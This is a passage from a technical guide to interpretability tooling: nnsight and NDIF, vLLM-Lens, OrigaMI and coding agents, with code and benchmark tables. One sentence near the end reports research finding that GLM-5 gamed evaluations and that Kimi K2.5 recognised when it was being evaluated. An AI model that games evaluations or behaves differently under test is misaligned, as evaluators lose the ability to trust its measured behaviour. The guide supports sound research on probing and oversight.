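    total = (cache["blocks.0.hook_in"] + cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_out"]
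             + cache["blocks.0.mlp.hook_out"])
    print("sum of layer 0:", gap(total, cache["blocks.0.hook_out"]))

    bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()
    processed = bridge(ids)
    print("processed logits:", gap(processed, original))
    print("processed log-probabilities:",
          gap(processed.log_softmax(-1), original.log_softmax(-1)))
```

The gap for the processed logits can be large, because centring the unembedding shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. The other four values should be zero or close to it. An error like the one in ERNIE would show up in the first line, and active dropout would show up in the second. Some models need a different third test, because not every architecture adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream the way GPT-2 does. If a model is too large to load twice, the user can save the Hugging Face logits for a few short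 texts, delete the Hugging Face model from memory, and then load the bridge.

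## nnsight and experiments on models run elsewhere

Some models are too large for most researchers to load. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, stored as 2-byte numbers, take up 810 GB, enough to fill almost six of Nvidia's H200 graphics cards. nnsight lets a researcher write an experiment on a laptop and send it to a machine that already has the model in memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs such machines for researchers to share, and its team also develops nnsight. The same code works for GPT-2 on the laptop, which is the easiest way to learn nnsight.

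### An edit written as ordinary Python

Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, called a trace, the user writes code that reads and edits activations as if they already existed. The example below adapts code from NDIF's *nnsight* package page for version 0.8.4 (November 2026).

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

prompt = "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

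with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0              # zero layer 0
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output.save()     # 1 x 10 x 768
    scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(hidden))
    middle = scores[0, -1].argmax(-1).save()
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(middle))
```

When Python enters the block, nnsight collects the code inside without running it, because there are no activations yet. It then starts the forward pass and runs the user's code alongside it. The first line accesses the output of layer 0, so the code pauses until the model has computed that layer, then overwrites the real tensor with zeros. The next line accesses layer 6, so the model continues the forward pass with the zeros until it has computed that layer.

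The next two lines need no further values from the model. They pass the hidden state through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which the model itself doesn't use until after layer 11. This is the logit lens from the name task, applied to one layer. The last line waits for the forward pass to finish. After the block, only values marked with `save()` are available.

The zeroing line removes more than the work of layer 0. A GPT-2 layer puts out the whole residual stream, so setting its output to zero also erases the embeddings of all ten tokens. The later layers then compute the same vector at every position and for every prompt, and `middle` no longer has anything to do with the Eiffel Tower. Comparing `hidden[0, 0]` with `hidden[0, -1]` confirms this, since the two should agree apart from rounding. To remove only what layer 0 adds, the user can zero its two parts instead:

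```python
    model.transformer.h[0].attn.output[0][:] = 0
    model.transformer.h[0].mlp.output[:] = 0
```

The attention module returns a tuple, which is why its line needs the extra `[0]`.

The package page's own logit lens example contains a slip. Its heading promises a middle layer, but the code reads `h[-1]`, the last one. The final LayerNorm and unembedding then repeat the model's own last steps, so the printed answer, " Paris", is simply GPT-2's normal prediction. A loop over all twelve layers shows where that answer first appears:

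```python
import nnsight

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    guesses = nnsight.save([])
    for i in range(12):
        hidden = model.transformer.h[i].output
        scores = model.lm_head(model.transformer.ln_f(hidden))
        guesses.append(scores[0, -1].argmax(-1))

print([model.tokenizer.decode(g) for g in guesses])
```

The last entry must match the model's real prediction, which gives the user a free test of the code.

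Activation patching takes two traces. This is the France-to-Italy patch from the first section, without hooks or handles:

```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    mlp5 = model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output.save()

with model.trace("The capital of Italy is"):
    model.transformer.h[5].mlp.output = mlp5
    patched = model.output.logits.save()
```

nnsight can also run several prompts in one forward pass. Each prompt gets its own `invoke` block, and the code in that block sees only that prompt's rows of the batch:

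```python
with model.trace() as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke("The capital of France is"):
        france = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()
    with tracer.invoke("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
        tower = model.transformer.h[6].output[:, -1].save()
```

These prompts have five and seven tokens, so the shorter one needs padding. As with raw hooks, the padding has to be on the left for position −1 to be the last real token of both prompts. `model.tokenizer.padding_side` shows which side the tokenizer pads.

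### From a recorded graph to interleaved code

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), presented at ICLR 2025, describes an earlier design. In that version, reading `.output` returned a proxy, a stand-in for a value that the model would compute later, so the code in the block never handled a real activation. Every operation on a proxy added a node to a graph and returned another proxy. By the end of the block, this intervention graph was a complete record of the experiment, and nnsight ran it together with the model.

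The paper defines the model's own computation as a graph

$$C = (V, A, E)$$

where *V* contains the values, *A* the operations, and *E* the connections between them. An edit is a small graph of the same kind, *C′* = (*V′*, *A′*, *E′*), with two sets of connections to the model:

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters, $\mathcal{G}$, carry values from the model into the edit's operations, and the setters, $\mathcal{S}$, carry the results back into the model. For example, if an edit doubles the output of an MLP, a getter takes the output to the operation "multiply by 2", and a setter passes the result to the addition that updates the residual stream. The combined graph can't contain a cycle. Layer 6 depends on layer 2, so an edit can't use the output of layer 6 to change layer 2 in the same forward pass.

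Because the graph was separate from the model, a user could store it as a JSON file, keep it under version control, and send it to another machine. nnsight could also save memory by deleting each value once no remaining node needed it. `save()` added a node that never released its value, so the value was still available when the run ended.

The drawback was that nnsight had to be able to record everything the user wrote. The team wrapped 217 basic PyTorch operations, and the paper's sample code for training a probe imports nnsight's own versions of `list` and `log`. Conditions were awkward too, since during recording there was no number to test. Version 0.8.4 gives the code real tensors, so an ordinary `if` works:

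```python
with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output
    if hidden[0, -1].norm() > 100:
        hidden[0, -1] *= 0.5
```

The drawback is that the order of the lines now matters, because the code runs alongside the model and can't go back to a layer that has already finished. In the graph design, each read belonged to its own module's hook, so a user could save layer 2 before layer 1.

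### Errors in a first trace

Forgetting `save()` is the simplest mistake. A variable set inside the block but not saved is undefined afterwards, so the next line usually fails. In a notebook the result can be worse, because later code can pick up an old value of `hidden` from an earlier cell and plot data from the wrong experiment. Using different names for different traces makes this less likely.

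When collecting many values in a list, the user needs to save the list itself, as in `guesses = nnsight.save([])` above. Creating the list inside the block also keeps the code ready for remote use, because a list created outside the block exists on the user's computer, and a server could at best append to a copy of it.

`save()` keeps a tensor but doesn't copy it, so a later edit in place changes the saved value too:

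```python
    before = model.transformer.h[0].output.save()
    model.transformer.h[0].output[:] = 0       # before is now zero as well
```

Writing `.output.clone().save()` in the first line fixes this.

Reading modules in the wrong order causes an error whose reason isn't obvious from the code:

```python
    second = model.transformer.h[2].output.save()
    first = model.transformer.h[1].output.save()
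```

Code in an nnsight trace has to access modules in the order they run, which NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* calls a critical rule. If one line reads a later layer and the next reads layer 1, layer 1 has already run by the time the first line gets its tensor, so the second line can't read layer 1's output. The fix is to read the earlier module first and keep its value in a variable until the code needs it. Within a GPT-2 layer, the order is attention, then the MLP, then the layer's output. An edit to layer 2 that depends on layer 6 takes two traces.

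Calling a module is different from reading its output. The logit lens can call `ln_f` at any point because the user supplies the input, but reading `ln_f.output` means waiting for the model's own final LayerNorm. Gradients also need separate treatment, because PyTorch computes them from the last layer back to the first. They have their own block inside the trace:

```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
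    hidden = model.transformer.h[6].output
    with model.output.logits.sum().backward():
        grad = hidden.grad.save()
```

Loops over generated tokens go wrong when they have no end. Generating five tokens takes five forward passes, and `tracer.iter` lets the code repeat its reads in each one:

```python
n = 5
with model.generate(prompt, max_new_tokens=n) as tracer:
    states = nnsight.save([])
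    for step in tracer.iter[:n]:
        states.append(model.transformer.h[6].output[0, -1])
    ids = tracer.result.save()
```

With `tracer.iter[:]`, the loop would wait for a sixth pass that never starts, and the line that saves `ids` would never run. The limit should match `max_new_tokens`, so the code uses `n` for both. Even a loop with a limit can run out of passes if the model produces its end-of-text token early. Hugging Face's `min_new_tokens` option prevents that, but it forces the model to keep generating text when it would have stopped.

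nnsight's `scan` function works out the shape of every activation without real data, so it can catch many shape errors before the model runs. It would have caught a mistake in the paper's probe example, which builds a probe for vectors of 4,096 numbers but trains it on Llama 3.1 405B, whose residual stream is 16,384 wide.

### What travels to the server and back

To run a trace on NDIF, the user registers for a key and adds `remote=True`:

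```python
from nnsight import CONFIG, TransformersModel

CONFIG.set_default_api_key("YOUR_NDIF_KEY")
llama = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")

with llama.trace("The capital of France is", remote=True):
    last = llama.model.layers[15].output[:, -1].save()
```

The model line omits `dispatch=True` this time, so nnsight downloads only the model's configuration and builds a version with placeholders instead of weights. The user can still refer to modules by name. These names come from the original model, so a trace written for GPT-2 needs rewriting for Llama unless the user works through nnterp.

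In the graph version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, nnsight sends the input and the intervention graph to NDIF, which queues the request for the right model. NDIF divides a very large model among several graphics cards. Each card holds a slice of every weight matrix and receives the whole graph. When the graph needs an activation that is spread over several cards, NDIF assembles the full tensor, applies the user's operations, and divides the result again, so the user can write the edit as if the model were on a single card. Finally, the server stores the saved values and notifies the user's computer, which downloads them.

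Only the saved values travel back, so the user should save as little as possible. Take a text of 1,000 tokens on Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers. By the formula for cache size in the first section, the residual stream at every layer and position takes

1 × 1,000 × 16,384 × 126 × 2 = 4,128,768,000 bytes,

or about 4.1 GB. At 60 MB per second, the download takes more than a minute. The last token alone takes 4.1 MB and arrives in a fraction of a second. If the user wants only a logit difference, the trace can compute it on the server and save a single number.

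An experiment with many forward passes can run in a `session`, which sends several traces as one request. Later traces can use values from earlier ones without the user having to download and re-upload them. The paper's examples use sessions to train probes and small add-on weights on the server.

Users share one loaded copy of each model, and their requests run one at a time. An edit applies only to the request that contains it, so the next user gets the original model. Users can't change the shared weights, because they work on a copy of any parameters they access. For models that require permission, nnsight has to download the configuration from Hugging Face, which checks whether the user has access. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues plan to put several users' prompts into one batch, but in the version they tested, each request had its own forward pass.

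### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF because they saw interpretability research falling behind the models that companies release. To measure the gap, they took the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and kept the 184 papers that study the internals of open-weight transformers. They left out papers that were published before 2019, had no experiments, or used only closed or custom models. For each paper they kept, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects where guessing earns 25 percent.

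In 60.6 percent of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40 percent. Few papers studied models that scored 70 percent or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model had 2.7 times as many parameters as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it had 10.3 times as many.

The team suggests that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. A laboratory with 80 GB graphics cards can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but a model with 530 billion needs 1 TB of memory and has to run on several machines at once. The survey can't confirm that explanation because it records which models people used but not why. Some researchers choose small models on purpose, as in the name task. The sample also comes from the references of a single survey, and the team estimated some older models' MMLU scores from those of similarly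 sized models.

### Benchmarks against a cluster and Petals

The paper's speed tests use activation patching on one batch of 32 examples from the name task. The team first compared nnsight with TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit on a cluster machine with four H100 cards. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four libraries took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds per patching run. TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load the model, against 6.0 for nnsight, probably because the old loader converted the weights. It was also slower at patching GPT2-XL, taking 0.21 seconds against 0.07, which the paper doesn't discuss. The team concludes that users with their own hardware should choose a library for its features, and the results support that except in the two cases where TransformerLens was slower.

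The comparison between a cluster and NDIF used the same kind of hardware for both. The first four columns of figures below are the paper's measurements in seconds. The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of patching runs after which loading the model on the cluster would have been faster overall.

| Model | Load, cluster | Load, NDIF | Patch, cluster | Patch, NDIF | Runs to break even |
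|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 9 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 0.42 | 1.89 | 2.74 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 | 114 |

NDIF has almost no loading time because the model is already in memory, but each patching run is slower because the request travels over the network. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution improves runtime for models of 3 billion parameters and more. In their detailed results, however, patching alone was slower on NDIF at all eight sizes of OPT they tested. With loading time included, a single run was faster on NDIF from 1.3 billion parameters up.

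The delay adds up in a long sweep like the name task, which took 972 forward passes. Sending them separately to Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.38 extra seconds each, would add about six minutes. A session or larger batches would avoid most of that. Many users don't have a cluster and can't load a 70-billion-parameter model in 44 seconds or at all, which matters most to them but isn't reflected in the benchmark.

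Petals, an older system, splits the work of running a large model among volunteers' computers, which each hold some of the layers and pass hidden states along. The team ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one A6000 card, over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast for ordinary inference. NDIF was significantly faster for patching, although the paper gives this result only as a chart.

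The difference comes from where the edit takes place. With Petals, the hidden states have to travel to the user's computer for the edit and then back to the server. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens and a model 4,096 numbers wide, that is 3.9 MB in each direction at 2 bytes per number, or 0.13 seconds of transfer for every edited layer. NDIF edits the activations on the server and returns only the logit difference. The test favours NDIF, since Petals was designed mainly for ordinary inference, but it measures the kind of work interpretability researchers need to do.

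### Who can use NDIF, and for what

NDIF is open and, according to its sign-up page, free for researchers. It runs on H200 and A40 cards in Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator, so a researcher elsewhere may have nnsight but no access to the hosted models. NDIF also offers Workbench, a web page for running experiments without code.

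The choice of models is limited. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows four examples: Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also offers to deploy others on demand, including training checkpoints. Each large model occupies GPUs that no other model can use in the meantime, so someone has to choose which ones to host. Llama-3.1-405B dates from July 2024, and if the service doesn't keep adding newer models, the gap in the survey will return for its users.

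Waiting times on a shared server depend on other users' requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated between 1 and 100 users who each sent short prompts to Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU and saved the output of a random layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. These requests were among the smallest a user can make. A long training session could delay everyone behind it in the queue for much longer, which would make it harder to test guesses with quick plots, as in the Othello project.

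Moving from graphs to ordinary Python also makes it harder to share a server safely. The paper contrasts its graph with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool whose users run arbitrary code and therefore each need their own copy of the model. A request from version 0.8.4 presumably has to carry the user's code, so NDIF must restrict that code in some other way. A trace that opens a local file or imports a private package can work on a laptop and fail on the server. If the server and the laptop have different versions of the transformers library, a layer may also return a tuple on one and a tensor on the other.

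The service depends on a US National Science Foundation grant to a team at Northeastern University, according to NDIF, and Delta is also part of the foundation's computing programme. If the grant ended, nnsight would still work on users' own machines. Other institutions could also run the server software, which is open source, but they would have to supply their own graphics cards.

Researchers cannot use nnsight to study the internals of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer nnsight-style access and still keep their weights secret. Hiding the parameters would not be enough, because a linear module without an offset computes *y* = *xW*, and a user who saves *x* and *y* for enough tokens can solve for *W*. If *x* has 4,096 numbers, 4,096 linearly independent examples are enough. A company would therefore have to limit which activations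 users can save, and how many, which would rule out some experiments that researchers can run on open-weight models.

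## vLLM-Lens and activation collection from very large models

Researchers with enough graphics cards to run a very large open-weight model still need a way to collect its activations at a useful speed. Such models normally run in a serving engine, a program that generates text for many users at once, and ordinary hooks work badly there. vLLM-Lens is a plugin that reads and steers the residual stream inside vLLM, an open-source serving engine. According to its package page, *vLLM-lens*, Alan Cooney developed the plugin. It appeared in 2026 on the GitHub account of the UK's AI Security Institute.

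### Why ordinary hooks fail in a serving engine

In a notebook, a hook receives a tensor of texts × tokens × width. vLLM instead builds a new batch for every forward pass, in which some requests contribute a whole prompt and others only their latest token. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how engines of this kind join all these tokens into one table, with a row for each token and no separate dimension for texts. The usual expression for the last token, `output[:, -1]`, then picks the last number in every token's vector without raising an error. `output[-1]` also runs without an error, but it picks only the last token of whichever request is at the bottom of the table.

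vLLM also avoids running Python during most forward passes. When it starts, it records the sequence of GPU operations for a range of batch sizes, in what Nvidia calls a CUDA graph, and later replays the recording. A replay doesn't run any Python, so a hook never fires. The user can switch replay off, but the CPU then has to launch every operation separately, which slows generation.

Copying activations to the computer's main memory slows inference further if the model has to wait for each copy. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* measured this with an earlier version of vLLM Hook, IBM's plugin for vLLM. At only one request per second, the typical wait for the first token rose from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, depending on the model.

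Large models add a further difficulty because they don't fit on one card. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer among several cards, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different cards or machines, as the Kempner Institute's *Distributed Inference* explains. In the example in Red Hat's *Pipeline Parallelism*, the first of four stages runs layers 1 to 8 and the second runs layers 9 to 16. A hook on layer 12 therefore has to be in the process that runs the second stage.

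Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts together. If one GPU computes 2 and another 3, both hold 5 after the addition. Every GPU then has a full copy of the residual stream, so reading one copy is enough. Steering has to change every copy, because otherwise the GPUs would continue with different values.

Large installations often split each layer across several GPUs and also divide the model into pipeline stages. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange data in every layer, while a pipeline stage only passes activations to the next stage. vLLM (2024) tested Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100 GPUs, with and without a fast InfiniBand network between the machines. Without InfiniBand, two pipeline stages of eight GPUs each performed 6.6 times better than splitting every layer across all 16. With InfiniBand, the two arrangements performed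 about equally well.

### Finding the rows that belong to one request

To use vLLM-Lens, the user adds a list of layers or some steering vectors to an ordinary generation request. The plugin intercepts the request and attaches hooks inside vLLM's worker processes (normally one process per GPU). At each forward pass, the hooks read vLLM's `req_ids`, which lists the requests in the batch, and its `query_start_loc`, which gives the row where each request starts, followed by the total number of rows.

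Take the two prompts from the nnsight example, "The capital of France is" with five tokens and "The Eiffel Tower is in" with seven. If both arrive together, three forward passes could look like this:

| Pass | Tokens in the batch | `query_start_loc` | Rows of the Eiffel request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 France, 7 Eiffel | 0, 5, 12 | 5 to 11 |
| 2 | 1 France, 1 Eiffel | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 Eiffel, 4 from a new request | 0, 1, 5 | 0 |

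By the third pass the France request has finished and another has taken its place, so the Eiffel request has moved to the top of the table. A hook that remembered row 1 would now read the new request. The code below shows the principle for the first pass, with a steering vector for the Eiffel request only:

```python
import torch

hidden = torch.zeros(12, 4)                # 12 tokens, toy width of 4
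starts = [0, 5, 12]                        # query_start_loc
requests = ["france", "eiffel"]            # req_ids
steer = {"eiffel": torch.ones(4)}
saved = {}

for name, first, end in zip(requests, starts, starts[1:]):
    if name in steer:
        hidden[first:end] += steer[name]
    saved[name] = hidden[first:end].clone()

print(saved["france"].shape, saved["france"].sum())    # 5 x 4, sum 0
print(saved["eiffel"].shape, saved["eiffel"].sum())    # 7 x 4, sum 28
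```

After three passes, the Eiffel request has 7 + 1 + 1 = 9 saved rows for ten tokens of text, because the model has produced the tenth token but not yet processed it. vLLM often runs a few steps further than a request needs, so vLLM-Lens trims the surplus rows before returning the activations. Until then, it keeps the activations losslessly compressed in main memory. With tensor parallelism, it reads activations from one GPU but applies steering on all of them.

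vLLM-Lens also works through Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating models. This request returns the residual stream at one layer:

```python
from inspect_ai.model import ChatMessageUser, GenerateConfig, get_model

model = get_model("vllm-lens/meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct")
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [15]}},
)
messages = [ChatMessageUser(content="What is the capital of France?")]
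output = await model.generate(messages, config=config)
resid = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

The longer example on the package page uses an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations inserted into it. One request collects a vector from the residual stream. A second request inserts that vector at a chosen token and layer, and loads a small set of extra weights that turn the same model into the oracle. Both requests go to the same running vLLM engine, which can process them alongside ordinary requests.

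### The speed benchmark

vLLM-Lens' developers compared it with other tools by generating 1,000 completions of prompts from the Alpaca dataset with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Each tool also had to save the residual stream of one layer for every token. The table converts their results to running times, with vLLM-Lens as 1.

| Tool | Relative running time |
|---|---|
| vLLM, no activations saved | about 0.8 |
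| vLLM-Lens | 1 |
| Hugging Face Transformers | 8.1 |
| nnsight 0.6.3 with its vLLM backend | 10.6 |
| TransformerLens | 44.8 |

Most of the advantage over Hugging Face comes from vLLM itself. Saving activations made vLLM about 20 percent slower, so without that slowdown it would be almost ten times as fast as Hugging Face. The libraries ran at nearly the same speed on Llama-3.1-8B in the nnsight paper's benchmark, but it used single forward passes on a fixed batch, which an engine can do little to speed up. Generating 1,000 texts of different lengths takes many small passes, and vLLM can add a new text to the batch as soon as one ends.

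Even on the same inference engine, the overhead of collecting activations depends on the library. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* collected activations from seven places in each layer while generating text with Hugging Face. On average, PyTorch hooks added 47 percent overhead and nnsight added 62 percent. The paper's own tool kept overhead to 3.6 percent by copying activations to a buffer on the GPU and moving them to main memory in the background.

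The vLLM-Lens developers caution that they ran every test on Isambard, the cluster on which they had tuned their tool, and used each library's default settings. vLLM chooses its batch size automatically. For tools without that feature, they started at 512 texts and halved the number until the run fitted in memory, so a user who tuned the settings more carefully might narrow the gap. However, they expect vLLM-Lens to have a larger advantage in realistic audits, where some requests need steering, some need a probe and others need neither, because it can mix all of these in one batch.

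The slow nnsight result was already out of date when it was published. The researchers attribute it mostly to problems that a later change to nnsight's code addressed. In a provisional test of that change, nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four. NDIF lists a vLLM wrapper among the features of nnsight 0.8.4 but gives no speeds, and there seems to be no published comparison of that release with vLLM-Lens. The gap has probably closed on one GPU, but it is unknown whether it has closed on several.

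### Models of up to a trillion parameters

For models that need several machines, the developers instead timed a complete evaluation, which ran three lie-detection probes on the 371 samples of a role-playing dataset. Each machine had four H100 GPUs. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the running time.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pipeline stages × cards per stage | Time (min:s) | Card-minutes |
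|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 1 × 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 120 | 1 × 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 4 × 4 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM 5 (FP8) | 745 | 5 × 4 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1,000 | 4 × 4 | 4:26 | 71 |

Kimi-K2.5 has 37 times as many parameters as Gemma but took little more than twice as long. It ran on eight times as many cards, and all the models here except Gemma are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. The number format matters too. Kimi's run must have used a format more compact than 2 bytes per parameter, because at that size the weights would take up 2 TB, more than its sixteen H100 cards can hold.

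A researcher with access to such a cluster can therefore test a probe on Kimi-K2.5 in under five minutes and revise it the same afternoon. The table doesn't compare vLLM-Lens with any other tool. The developers tried nnsight's vLLM backend on several machines, but it ran out of memory with more than about 100 samples, even on small models.

### What the speed costs

vLLM-Lens reads and steers only the residual stream. It has no access to attention patterns, separate heads or MLP outputs, so it can't reproduce most of the name task's circuit analysis. The package page recommends nnsight or TransformerLens to users who need more flexibility, and says that anyone who wants another kind of hook has to edit the source code.

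Patching the residual stream should still be possible, because adding the difference between two activations has the same effect as replacing one with the other:

$$x_{corrupted} + (x_{clean} - x_{corrupted}) = x_{clean}$$

The user would collect both activations, subtract them, and send the difference as a steering vector for one layer and position. A sweep over 61 layers and 15 positions would then take 915 short requests, which the engine can batch in any grouping.

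Prefix caching can interfere with such a sweep. When two prompts begin with the same words, vLLM can reuse the attention keys and values it stored for the earlier one. If the earlier request was steered, the stored keys and values carry the steering into the new request. Blum and colleagues say their own system doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix. It is safest to switch prefix caching off, then send the same prompt with and without steering and check that the unsteered answer matches one from a fresh engine.

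A plugin that depends on an engine's internals also needs maintenance whenever they change. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* announces a complete rewrite of the code that prepares and runs each batch. The public interface stays the same, but plugins work below it. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of IBM's plugin, built for this rewritten code. The plugin captures queries and keys as well as hidden states, so the user can recompute the attention patterns of chosen heads afterwards, and it keeps CUDA graphs by default. The report calls the slowdown during generation small but gives no measurements.

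### OrigaMI: interventions inside the recorded graph

OrigaMI, by Blum and colleagues, also extends vLLM but takes a different approach. The user describes an intervention in a small Python-based language, naming the layers, the place within each layer, the operation and any condition. For example, an intervention might add a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23 if the activation at layer 12 is similar enough to a stored vector. Before vLLM starts, OrigaMI compiles this description into GPU operations and includes them in the CUDA graph, so they run on every replay without any Python.

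The recording is fixed, but the requests in the batch keep changing. OrigaMI therefore keeps a table in GPU memory with one bit for each combination of request and intervention, and updates it before every pass. The recorded operations check the bits and change only the rows each intervention applies to. vLLM-Lens solves the same bookkeeping problem with slices in Python.

OrigaMI can also export attention weights, which fast engines never store in full because modern attention code processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals. OrigaMI saves each weight above a threshold chosen by the user. A token's weights add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed a threshold of 0.01. For a text of 16,000 tokens, that limits each head to 1.6 million saved weights instead of 256 million. On Llama-3.1-8B, saving weights this way increased the time between output tokens by 4.9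 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing them.

OrigaMI reduced vLLM's throughput by an average of 1.84 percent across nine interventions and four models. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B with OrigaMI increased the time per token by 1.2 percent, compared with 154 percent for nnsight and 443 percent for TransformerLens. Blum and colleagues attribute the larger increases to the loss of CUDA graphs. That can't fully explain the TransformerLens result, because TransformerLens runs without vLLM and so also lacks its other optimisations.

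Blum and colleagues didn't test vLLM-Lens, and the 20 percent slowdown reported for vLLM-Lens comes from a different task, so the two systems' figures aren't directly comparable. OrigaMI's largest test model had 123 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs with tensor parallelism, a much smaller setup than Kimi-K2.5 on sixteen. OrigaMI suits a company that wants to run the same monitors on every request for months. It is less convenient for a researcher who often tries new ideas, because each new kind of intervention must be compiled before the engine starts. Restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and about a minute for larger ones such as Qwen3-32B. With vLLM-Lens, researchers specify the layers and vectors in each request.

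In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) applied the logit lens to models of up to 70 billion parameters on four cards without using vLLM. Their system saves the newest token's activations at each step and converts them to vocabulary scores only after generation ends. The reported speedup of up to 41 times depends heavily on the baseline, which was their own version of an older tool that repeats the forward pass for every layer. The paper's numbers also need checking before anyone relies on them, because one table's caption still contains the instruction "Replace dummy values with measured results", and another table reports steering at layers 35 and 62 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only 32 layers.

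### Generating first and reading afterwards

Many probing experiments don't require any of these systems. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) tests whether a model's decision to call a tool is detectable before the model starts to reason. The team generated the texts with plain vLLM, then ran each finished text through the model once more with forward hooks to collect activations just before the reasoning began, at several points within it, and at the end.

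One pass over the finished text gives the same activations as generating it token by token, apart from rounding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This pass is fast because it processes all the tokens together. Saving the token IDs along with the text avoids mismatches, since tokenizing the text again can split some words differently.

The method can't steer a model during generation. It also needs a second copy of the model in a library that supports hooks, which is hard to set up when the model is spread over four machines. vLLM-Lens was written partly to avoid switching between two libraries.

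### Which experiments need a large model

Researchers need a large model when the behaviour they want to study doesn't occur in small ones. The vLLM-Lens developers cite work by Read and colleagues, who found that Kimi K2.5 could recognise that it was being evaluated and that GLM-5 gamed evaluations, but did not find the same in smaller models. Researchers also need a large model when their question is about a particular large model, for example whether a lie-detection probe works on the system that people will use.

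vLLM-Lens suits most such experiments well because they need only the residual stream, at a few layers and for many long texts. It also suits steering tests on whole conversations, because their results depend on the text the model generates.

Circuit analysis is better done on a small model, because it needs access to individual heads and many short runs, most of which the researcher chooses after seeing an earlier plot. New methods are also easier to test on a model where the answers are already known, such as GPT-2 small or Othello-GPT. Even a probe meant for Kimi-K2.5 is worth trying first on a smaller model such as Gemma 3 27B, where the same evaluation used about 4 GPU-minutes instead of 71. An off-by-one error in the token positions will usually show up on the smaller model too.

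## Coding agents that write interpretability experiments

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects code with little human direction. Coding agents can produce many of the scripts in the sections above because the scripts are short and call libraries with public documentation. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on research agents, calls the field a "dream problem" for them. Most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims by intervening in the model. However, code can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

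### Documentation written for agents

Without newer documentation, an agent writes library code from what the model learned in training, and the libraries have changed since then. TransformerLens 3 has a new loader and new names for hook points, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. Larson explains that the old names still work. That helps people with old notebooks, but it also lets an agent mix the two versions without getting an error.

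nnsight has changed even more, and NDIF offers agents current documentation in several forms. One is an installable skill, a packaged set of instructions, for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Another is Context7, a service that supplies documentation on request. Users can also give the agent two files directly: `CLAUDE.md`, which points to the guide for each kind of task, and `NNsight.md`, which explains the library's internals.

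TransformerLens' maintainers want agents to extend the library itself. When version 3.0 came out in April 2026, Larson was working on a Claude tool that generates the foundation of a new adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job. Writing adapters suits agents well because the project's test suite compares each adapter's outputs with the original model's, which gives the agent a correct answer to aim for that a new experiment lacks.

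vLLM-Lens' developers found that agents could add new hooks to their plugin fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. They describe vLLM's plugin system as poorly documented, which may be part of the reason.

### Scribe, an agent with a notebook

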